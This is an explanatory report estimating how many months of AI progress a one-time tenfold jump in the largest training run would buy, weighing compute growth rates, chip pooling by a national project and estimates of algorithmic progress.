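# How many years of progress a one-time tenfold jump in training compute buys

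## What training compute is and what a tenfold jump would mean

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to train an AI model. The largest training runs have grown four to five times a year for several years, and larger runs have mostly produced more capable models. A government thinking of concentrating its country's AI effort therefore has reason to ask how much progress would result if the largest run suddenly became ten times larger than it would otherwise have been. The usual answer is about eighteen months, because ordinary growth takes roughly that long to multiply the largest run by ten. That answer is correct for the size of the run, but the number may be different for what the resulting models can do or how fast they improve afterwards.

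A sudden jump is possible because rival companies each have only a share of the available chips. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that five leading developers each used the equivalent of 0.6 to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. A company can't use its competitors' chips in its own training run, but a government that took control of all the chips could combine them in one run.

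The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made an official proposal along these lines in November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, which it defined as systems that match or beat humans across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The Commission wanted multiyear contracting authority and funding for AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which moves a project's orders to the front of suppliers' queues. It did not propose merging the companies' computing power, and it offered no specific investment strategies, as Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style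 AI Initiative*. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, later treated consolidation of private computing resources as one of the defining features of such a project, which they thought could bring the growth of training compute forward by about two years.

### What goes into a training run

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. During training, a computer gives the network a piece of data, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

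Almost all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers with a decimal point. Each multiplication or addition, such as 3.5 × 7.1, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), which gives this example, also distinguishes FLOP from FLOP per second. FLOP measures the amount of work, and FLOP per second measures how fast a chip does it, much as kilometers differ from kilometers per hour.

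For language models a simple rule gives the total. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Two of the six run the network forward and four work out the corrections:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates training compute, in FLOP, as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, counting only the parameters that are active for each token. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten times that amount would be enough to train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text, if the developer splits the increase evenly.

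Training compute also equals the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the length of the run. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At the 40 percent utilization that Berg and Ho assume, 100,000 H100s running for a hundred days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

So training compute can grow through more chips, longer runs and better chips, and developers have used all three. In Epoch AI's breakdown of large models since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.69 times a year, the length of runs 1.53 times and the speed of the hardware 1.41 times. (These multiply to about 3.6, somewhat short of the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured for training compute directly, because the records for each factor have different gaps.)

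Only an increase in the number of chips could supply most of a sudden tenfold jump. Chip speed improves gradually, and run length has a practical limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats runs of more than a year as unlikely, and extending a hundred-day run to a year would increase compute less than fourfold. The rest has to come from more chips, and a quick jump requires chips that somebody already has.

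### Which operations count

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text and so picks up broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the model. Much of the recent progress in post-training comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards good attempts, such as a correct proof or a program that runs.

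Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than ordinary training because the model must first generate the attempts it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts one forward pass to generate the attempts, another by a reference copy of the model, and then ordinary training on the results. Each forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token and ordinary training takes six, so the total is about ten.

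A count of training compute can no longer leave out post-training, as it could a few years ago. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on regulation, argued for counting pretraining alone, partly because later stages used comparatively little compute. Until September 2024, most language models used about a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers then began using new post-training methods to make reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and keep the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training matches the performance of $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the old kind.

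OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it beat the older model on many useful tasks. "The frontier" can mean the largest training runs or the most capable models, and in this case they were probably different. A tenfold jump in training compute raises the size of the largest runs by definition, but its effect on the capability of the best models has to be measured.

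Training compute also usually refers only to the final run, which produces the finished model. Before that run, a company tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test these ideas.

AI developers spend most of their research and development compute budget on work other than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on such compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they found 12.3 and 22.6 percent. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of the operations performed is probably higher because experiments leave chips idle more often.

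A state with pooled chips could put all the extra compute into one final training run and leave experiments at their old level, or it could enlarge both. People would describe either as a tenfold jump, but only the second gives researchers more compute to test new ideas. That may matter a good deal for later progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the rate at which algorithms improve as a function of experiment compute, not the size of the final run.

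### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is how much the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year as researchers find better network designs, training methods and data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the scores from 38 standard tests on a single scale and arrived at a central estimate of about sixfold a year. Their estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold, mostly because different families of models implied very different returns to compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and suggests that better data may account for much of it. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than several times a year.

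Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP this year and another with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP next year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given result to a third. Matching next year's model with this year's algorithms would take 12 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so effective compute has grown twelvefold, although training compute has grown only fourfold.

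*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies real trends in the same way and conservatively estimates growth of about tenfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold jump in the size of a run is worth about a year, well short of the usual eighteen months, because the same jump is being compared with faster growth.

The single multiplier hides the fact that some improvements help more at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of two designs, the transformer, which underlies most current language models, and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Most of the other innovations they tested did not depend on scale in this way, but the gain from switching to the transformer grew so much with scale that it dominates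 their reconstruction of progress up to 2023.

If they are right, part of what researchers record as algorithmic progress is a gain from training at larger scale, and a tenfold jump in compute would bring some of that gain immediately. It is hard to say how much because, as Epoch AI points out, the experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸ FLOP, hundreds of millions of times less than the largest known training run.

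### A lifted line and a steeper line

A quantity that quadruples every year looks flat on an ordinary chart for a while, then rises too steeply to fit. On a logarithmic chart, each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by ten, so growth at a steady rate appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. The baseline is the line training compute would have followed without any intervention.

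An intervention can cause a one-time jump, which raises this line without changing its slope, or a lasting acceleration, which makes the line steeper. The table shows both, with the baseline starting at a size of 1 and round growth rates chosen for illustration.

| Year | Baseline (×4 a year) | Tenfold jump, then ×4 a year | Acceleration to ×8 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 40 | 8 |
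| 2 | 16 | 160 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 640 | 512 |
| 4 | 256 | 2,560 | 4,096 |

After the jump, the lifted line runs parallel to the baseline. As long as both lines keep their slope, the lifted line stays ten times higher and the same number of months ahead. Those months are the lead time, which is how long the baseline takes to reach the level the jump led to.

The acceleration starts with no advantage and trails the jump for more than three years, but its lead over the baseline keeps growing. It reaches 64 in year 2, one year before the baseline does, and by year 4 it is two years ahead.

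In practice, a one-time jump in training compute is easy to confuse with a lasting acceleration. No state could assemble the chips and prepare a giant run overnight, so compute would climb steeply for a year or two before growth returned to its old rate. An observer in the middle of that climb would need later data to tell the two apart.

The same picture works for capability on any scale where steady progress gives a straight line, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. On that index, the line has already steepened once. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Larger training runs do not explain the change well, at least in its first year, because most of the leading models released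 in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, as Epoch AI noted in September 2025. A jump in training compute is neither necessary nor sufficient to steepen the capability line.

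## Setting the size of the jump and the growth rate it is compared with

An estimate of how many years of progress a jump is worth depends on how many times larger the biggest training run becomes and how fast the biggest runs would have grown anyway.

### How large a run a national project could manage

In July 2025 Berg and Ho worked out how large a training run the United States could complete by the end of 2027 if the government spent on AI as it once spent on the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion today. NASA took 0.8 percent at Apollo's peak, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho assumed their hypothetical project would receive the Apollo share for three consecutive years.

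An H100 delivers about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar of its price. Berg and Ho assumed that 80 percent of the budget goes on hardware and that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year. The run lasts a hundred days (8.64 million seconds) and the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed. They also assumed that the project trains with 8-bit numbers, which the chips handle twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones. That gives:

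0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Berg and Ho checked their estimate by extrapolating Nvidia's sales instead of using the government's budget. American buyers already had about $99 billion of hardware suitable for AI training, and on the existing trend they would spend around $230 billion a year on more. A project that took over most of this hardware would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. Berg and Ho estimated that a hundred-day run on those chips would use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, although the utilization and precision from their first calculation give about 1.9 × 10²⁹. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹.

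They then asked whether the country could power so many chips in one place, and calculated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could find that much power, because power companies were already planning to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the Defense Production Act would give the project's orders priority.

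The 7.4 gigawatt figure looks too low. Berg and Ho's assumptions produce it only if a chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed also draws 40 percent of its rated power, and real data centers need far more power than that. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 for the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At that ratio, the equivalent of 27 million H100s would need almost 30 gigawatts, and chips twice as efficient would still need about 15. A run of this size would probably have to be spread over several sites.

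A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be about 500 times larger than Grok 3, the largest model when Berg and Ho were writing. But Grok 3 came almost three years before the end of 2027. If the largest runs grew by a factor of four to five each year, they would reach 2 to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then without any project, and the project's run would be only five to ten times larger than that.

So the date of the comparison matters a great deal. If a government sets out to train a model with ten times the compute of today's largest and takes a year to prepare, the run will be only 2 to 2.5 times the baseline by then. Berg and Ho point out that preparation takes time because developers have to scale up their experiments and do trial runs before a very large run. They suggest this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected.

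### What pooling adds and what new money adds

An Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year would add less to AI spending than the comparison with Apollo suggests. Berg and Ho expected American companies to spend close to that much on Nvidia's hardware anyway, and the industry's spending has since far exceeded it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that capital spending on AI will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3 percent of US GDP. An Apollo-sized budget on top of that would raise spending by about a quarter, and by less in real terms if the extra demand pushed up chip prices.

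Most of the jump therefore has to come from pooling chips that companies already have or have ordered. Berg and Ho estimate in a footnote that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. The largest training run would grow by the same factor if the project gave it the same share of its chips as a company does. Berg and Ho think this would move scaling forward by about a year.

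More recent figures give a slightly smaller gain. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. The five together were using 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as much as OpenAI. The estimates are rough, especially for Google. If Google DeepMind was using 2.5 million, the top of Epoch AI's range, it was the largest developer, and pooling would have given it only 2.8 times as much compute as it had.

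Pooling alone could produce a tenfold jump only if the largest company held no more than a tenth of the pooled chips. OpenAI held 28 percent of the five companies' total. A government could add chips used for cloud services or ad selection to the pool, but the jump would still be less than tenfold. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to install. The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If its share of operating chips was the same, it had about 11.5 million, or 6.6 times OpenAI's number. That multiple is likely to shrink because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry.

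A state could make up the difference by changing what the chips do:

jump in the final run = (pooled chips ÷ largest company's chips) × (project's share for the final run ÷ company's share)

With 3.5 times as many chips, the final run needs about 2.9 times its usual share. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, and final runs probably took only about a tenth of the rest, based on Denain and Wu's figure for 2024. If a final run normally takes around 5 percent of all compute, tripling its share takes only another 10 percent of the total from experiments and users.

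Getting the chips to work together may be the harder part. Anthropic alone uses Nvidia's chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, and the five companies' machines are spread across many sites. Epoch AI reports that the largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. In a hundred days at 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Using much more compute than that would require a longer run or training across several sites.

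A tenfold jump is therefore a reasonable assumption for a determined national project. It is about the upper end of what Berg and Ho's full project would gain over the baseline, and roughly twice what they expect from consolidation alone.

### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI has measured the growth of training compute several times, with different selections of models.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
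|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× |
| Notable models, updated | 2010 to 2025 | 4.4× | see below |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× |
| Ten largest at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1× to 7.3× |
| Largest language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4× to 6× |

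Epoch AI's updated headline figure for notable models is 4.4, but the regression published with it, on 428 models, gave 4.7, with an interval from 4.3 to 5.2. The difference is small enough to ignore here.

The choice of models explains much of the rest. A model can count as notable because it is widely cited, set a record on a test or has many users, and many notable models are small. The ten largest models are the relevant comparison for a giant national run, and their training compute grew faster than that of notable models overall over the whole period since 2010.

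But their growth slowed around 2018. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that researchers in the early 2010s ran experiments far smaller than the available hardware allowed, so they could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. The rate of 4.2 for the later period leaves out two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3.

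Language models also went through a catch-up period. The training compute of notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017 to May 2024, because they started small and developers quickly scaled them up to match the largest systems in other fields. They caught up around the time of GPT-3 in 2020, and the largest ones have since grown by a factor of about five a year. Using 9.5 as the baseline would assume that catch-up growth continues after the catch-up has ended.

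These rates agree quite well, but they come from overlapping sets of models in one database, so the agreement is weaker evidence than six independent measurements would be. The intervals also describe how well a line fits past data. When Epoch AI repeated its analysis using only models released before GPT-3, it got rates of 3.2 for notable models and 6.9 for the largest ones, a much wider range than it gets today.

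### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

One way to test the trend is to project fourfold or fivefold annual growth from GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, and compare the result with later record runs. Epoch AI did this in 2024 for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, and both were close to the prediction. The table extends the test to later models, using run sizes from Epoch AI's database for all but the last.

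| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Predicted at 4× a year | Predicted at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 9.0 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 35 | 22 | 62 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 50 | 37 | 117 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | just under 100 | 190 | 770 |

Up to Grok 4, the record training runs lie between the predictions for growth of four and five times a year, and training compute grew 4.2 times a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The largest publicly estimated run for 2026 is well below both predictions. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a New York Times figure of "nearly an octillion" calculations, or just under 10²⁷, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is about half of what growth of four times a year predicts, about an eighth of what five times a year predicts, and only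 twice the compute of Grok 4, which came fourteen months earlier.

One model is not enough evidence to conclude that growth has stopped. Companies now publish little about their training runs, and Epoch AI has limited data on closed models after early 2025. Another company may have trained a larger model, and OpenAI may have larger ones that it hasn't released. Within OpenAI, training compute grew almost fivefold in the nineteen months from GPT-4.5 (2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP) to GPT-6 Astra, or by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

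OpenAI seems to have had enough chips for a larger run. About 290,000 H100s running for a hundred days at 40 percent utilization would supply GPT-6 Astra's training compute, and OpenAI had the equivalent of six times that many at the end of 2025. The company presumably had better uses for the rest, such as experiments and serving customers. If so, the baseline depends on how companies choose to use their chips as well as on how many they have, and they could choose differently next year.

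### Why growth may slow

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI finds that training time for the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, but that training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense.

The reason is that a run commits its developer to the chips and methods available when it starts. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have on a fixed date. If it starts earlier, it gets more days of computing, but with older technology. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year, so a day of training becomes about 4.05 times as productive with each year of waiting. The value of a run that lasts L years is then proportional to

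L × 4.05⁻ᴸ

which is highest when L = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.71 years. This is Epoch AI's central estimate of 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2. On the existing trend, the largest runs would reach the limit around May 2027, although the interval for that date stretches from August 2025 to September 2029.

Faster algorithmic progress lowers the limit on run length. The same formula gives 5.7 months at the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, and 4.6 months at a tenfold rate. Developers may therefore have less room to lengthen their runs than the nine-month figure implies. Once run length stops growing, compute growth of five times a year falls to about 3.6 times, and growth of four times a year falls to 2.9, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

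Adding chips faster looks difficult. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total in operation has grown faster, by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. But if sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, growth in the total will eventually slow to that rate.

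Growth of 2.5 times a year also fits the trend in budgets. The largest cloud companies have been raising capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more performance than a year earlier. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives about 2.5. For the computing power the world buys to grow fourfold a year, the industry would have to increase its spending about 2.7 times a year, from $1 trillion to $2.7 trillion and then to more than $7 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically.

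The leading developers' computing power can grow faster than the industry's for a while if they take a larger share of its chips. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and outside forecasts of power capacity imply that OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power will each grow about fourfold in 2026. Both plan to grow more slowly after that. Anthropic's power capacity is due to rise from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028, according to figures in *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026). If chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, as Berg and Ho assume, Anthropic's computing power would grow about fivefold in 2026, 2.7 times in 2027 and 2.2 times in 2028.

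The largest single data centers show a similar slowdown. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about two and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2. If nothing larger opens first, the record will have grown only a little over twofold a year.

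None of this forces growth in training compute to slow before 2028. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects that one Microsoft site in Wisconsin will be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra, it would need about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then, which that site could perform in less than two months.

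### Three baselines

A reasonable low baseline is growth of 2.5 times a year. Training compute would grow at this rate if runs stopped getting longer, the leading developers stopped pulling further ahead of the rest of the industry, and the largest run grew only as fast as sales of new chips. Growth from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra was even slower, but one step is too little data for a forecast.

The central baseline is fourfold growth a year, which is near the bottom of the measured rates and matches the recent growth of OpenAI's total computing power. It is set below 4.5, the middle of the usual range, because the limit on run length, the sales figures and the latest known run all point to slower growth.

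Growth of five times a year is high enough for the high baseline. Epoch AI's interval goes up to six, but even five would require developers to make up for the shortfall in 2026 and replace the growth that longer training runs used to provide. They could do this for a year or two by giving final training runs a larger share of their chips.

All three describe what American companies would have done without a national project. A foreign rival would start from a different point. Bogaart and colleagues report that China has received only about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, so a Chinese developer growing at the same rate would take longer to reach the size of the American run.

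## Turning the jump into months

The lead time is how long ordinary growth takes to catch up with the jump. If the largest run grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is gᵗ times its original size. It catches up with a jump of size J when gᵗ = J, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

lead time in years = log J ÷ log g

For a tenfold jump and fourfold yearly growth, the formula gives 1 ÷ 0.602 = 1.66 years, or 20 months. The table applies the formula to the three baselines and to yearly growth of 4.5 times, the middle of the usual range. It also covers fourfold and fivefold jumps, the sizes Berg and Ho expect from pooling the companies' chips without new spending.

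| Yearly growth of the largest run | Tenfold jump (months) | Fivefold jump (months) | Fourfold jump (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 17 | 12 | 10 |
| 4.5× | 18 | 13 | 11 |
| 4× | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| 2.5× | 30 | 21 | 18 |

If training compute grows four to five times a year, pooling alone gains 10 to 14 months, which agrees with Berg and Ho's estimate of about a year. Their estimate of two years for a full project depends on where the baseline starts. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029, about two years after their project would finish. If the baseline starts from Grok 3 instead, the project's run is five to ten times larger than the baseline, and the lead is 12 to 19 months.

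The same jump is worth more months when the baseline grows slowly, because everyone else needs longer to catch up. The resulting model is equally good in every row of the table, so a project with a 30-month lead at slow growth has gained no more capability than one with a 17-month lead at fast growth.

The method also works when growth is uneven. If the largest run grows fourfold in the first year and 2.5-fold in the second, it has grown tenfold after two years, so the lead is 24 months. Growth could slow like this if the slowdown in chip sales reaches the leading developers late. It hasn't yet reached their budgets. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although these figures also include serving customers.

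### When others would reach the same capability

The table shows when a run of the same size would have happened anyway. Other developers would match the capability of the project's model sooner, because better algorithms would let them do it with a smaller run.

If algorithms improve by a factor of a each year, effective compute grows by g × a, and the formula becomes

lead time in capability = log J ÷ (log g + log a)

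If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year, and a tenfold jump is worth 10 or 11 months. At 12-fold growth, the largest ordinary run after 11 months is 3.6 times its original size, but its algorithms are 2.8 times as efficient, so its effective compute has grown about tenfold (3.6 × 2.8). If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the jump is worth between eight and nine months.

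The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research uses a similar rate. A footnote in its *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* equates a year of overall AI progress with a roughly 15-fold increase in effective compute, so a tenfold jump is worth about ten months.

Multiplying the lead in size by the share of progress that comes from compute gives the same result. When compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, compute supplies log 4 ÷ log 12, or 56 percent, of the growth in effective compute. The lead in size is 20 months, and 56 percent of that is 11 months. This method is useful because some researchers estimate the share without giving a yearly rate.

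Estimates of compute's share of progress differ widely. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a list of one researcher's best guesses, attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress to algorithms. That leaves at most 20 to 40 percent for compute, which gives a lead of at most four to eight months. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that compute at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over its sample period, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. By those figures, compute supplied about 80 percent of the growth, which gives a lead of 16 months. The figures omit improvements that individual developers kept to themselves, so compute's true share is probably lower.

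### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. The ideal test would compare today's models with very large models trained with ten-year-old methods, but no one trained such models. Researchers have to infer the rate of progress from existing models or run experiments at a much smaller scale.

The estimate of about three times a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They scored 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on how well each predicted standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, a formula in which a model's error falls as its parameters and training data increase. They then added a factor that made each parameter and token count for more each year, and fitted the formula to the scores. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given result halves every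 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The version that Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference has a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months per doubling, or between 64-fold and 1.5-fold progress a year. If compute also grows fourfold a year, a tenfold jump equals 5 to 16 months of progress.

Their result also relies heavily on extrapolation. It implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, but the authors point out that they never observed a gain that large between any two models. Compute and algorithms also improved together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

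*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a further problem. How much compute developers choose to use may depend on how good their algorithms are. If the developers with the best algorithms also run the largest models, the statistical fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If they run smaller models, it is too high. In a simulation in the paper, the error reached a factor of four in either direction. Whitfill also speculatively applied some experimental results and found weak evidence that the 2024 estimate is nine times too high. If the true growth rate is a ninth of the estimate, algorithmic progress falls from three times a year to about 1.13 times, and a tenfold jump is worth 18 months.

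Later work tried to separate compute from algorithms by comparing models that share a training method. For their 2025 estimate of sixfold progress a year, Ho and colleagues measured how much capability rose with compute within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, using four sizes per generation. They subtracted that effect from the overall trend and counted the rest as algorithmic progress. The first two generations implied fivefold and fourfold progress a year, but Llama 3.1 implied twentyfold. Extra compute seemed to help less in that generation, so they attributed more of the trend to algorithms. They don't know why it helped less, and they trust that figure less than the others. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* applies a similar method to Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and estimates about 3.5-fold progress a year.

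Much higher figures come from measuring how quickly developers catch up with an existing capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of several scores on a combined benchmark. The median rate at which this requirement fell was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, so neither summary figure is very reliable. The author's overall guess for the next year was twentyfold.

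Catching up is easier than moving the frontier, because a follower knows the goal is possible and can train on the leading model's output. The baseline describes a world without the project, so it should use the frontier rate. But a real competitor may catch up sooner than in the baseline, especially if the project releases its model.

The most direct recent evidence comes from experiments by Patel and Han (2026) in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models on different combinations of methods and datasets, using one published method and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. When they changed both together, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they expect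 some improvements to matter more in larger runs. They also didn't test artificial training data or post-training, which have contributed a lot to recent models.

The table shows what these estimates imply for a tenfold jump when compute grows fourfold a year.

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Lead in capability (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small experiments | 1.57× | 15 |
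| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 11 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | 10 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 9 |
| Epoch AI, best guess including post-training | 10× | 7 |
| MIRI, catching up | 20× | 6 |

The highest rate in the table is about 13 times the lowest, but the longest lead is only 2.4 times the shortest because the formula uses logarithms. Bengio and colleagues give a range of two to six times a year, which translates to a lead of 9 to 13 months.

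### Gains that depend on the size of the run

These calculations assume that algorithms improve with time regardless of how large training runs are. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this is partly wrong. They tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 estimate with known improvements, but for small runs they could account for less than a hundredfold. When they extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP, the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the total rose to 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year.

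Two changes account for 88 percent of that larger total on a logarithmic scale: the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, and a correction to how developers divide extra compute between a larger model and more data. Both save more compute as runs get larger.

Ordinary developers would get the full benefit of such improvements only when their own runs were as large as the project's, so the improvements would not help them catch up early. The formula should therefore count only the algorithmic progress that would continue if the largest run stopped growing.

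Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, and increase the training compute every year. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold. Everyone at the frontier already uses transformers, so a forecast that added 63 percent a year to the baseline would count the gain from switching to transformers a second time.

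Excluding all gains that depend on scale leaves very little algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the remainder at 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 9 percent a year. A tenfold jump would then be worth almost 19 months, close to the lead in size.

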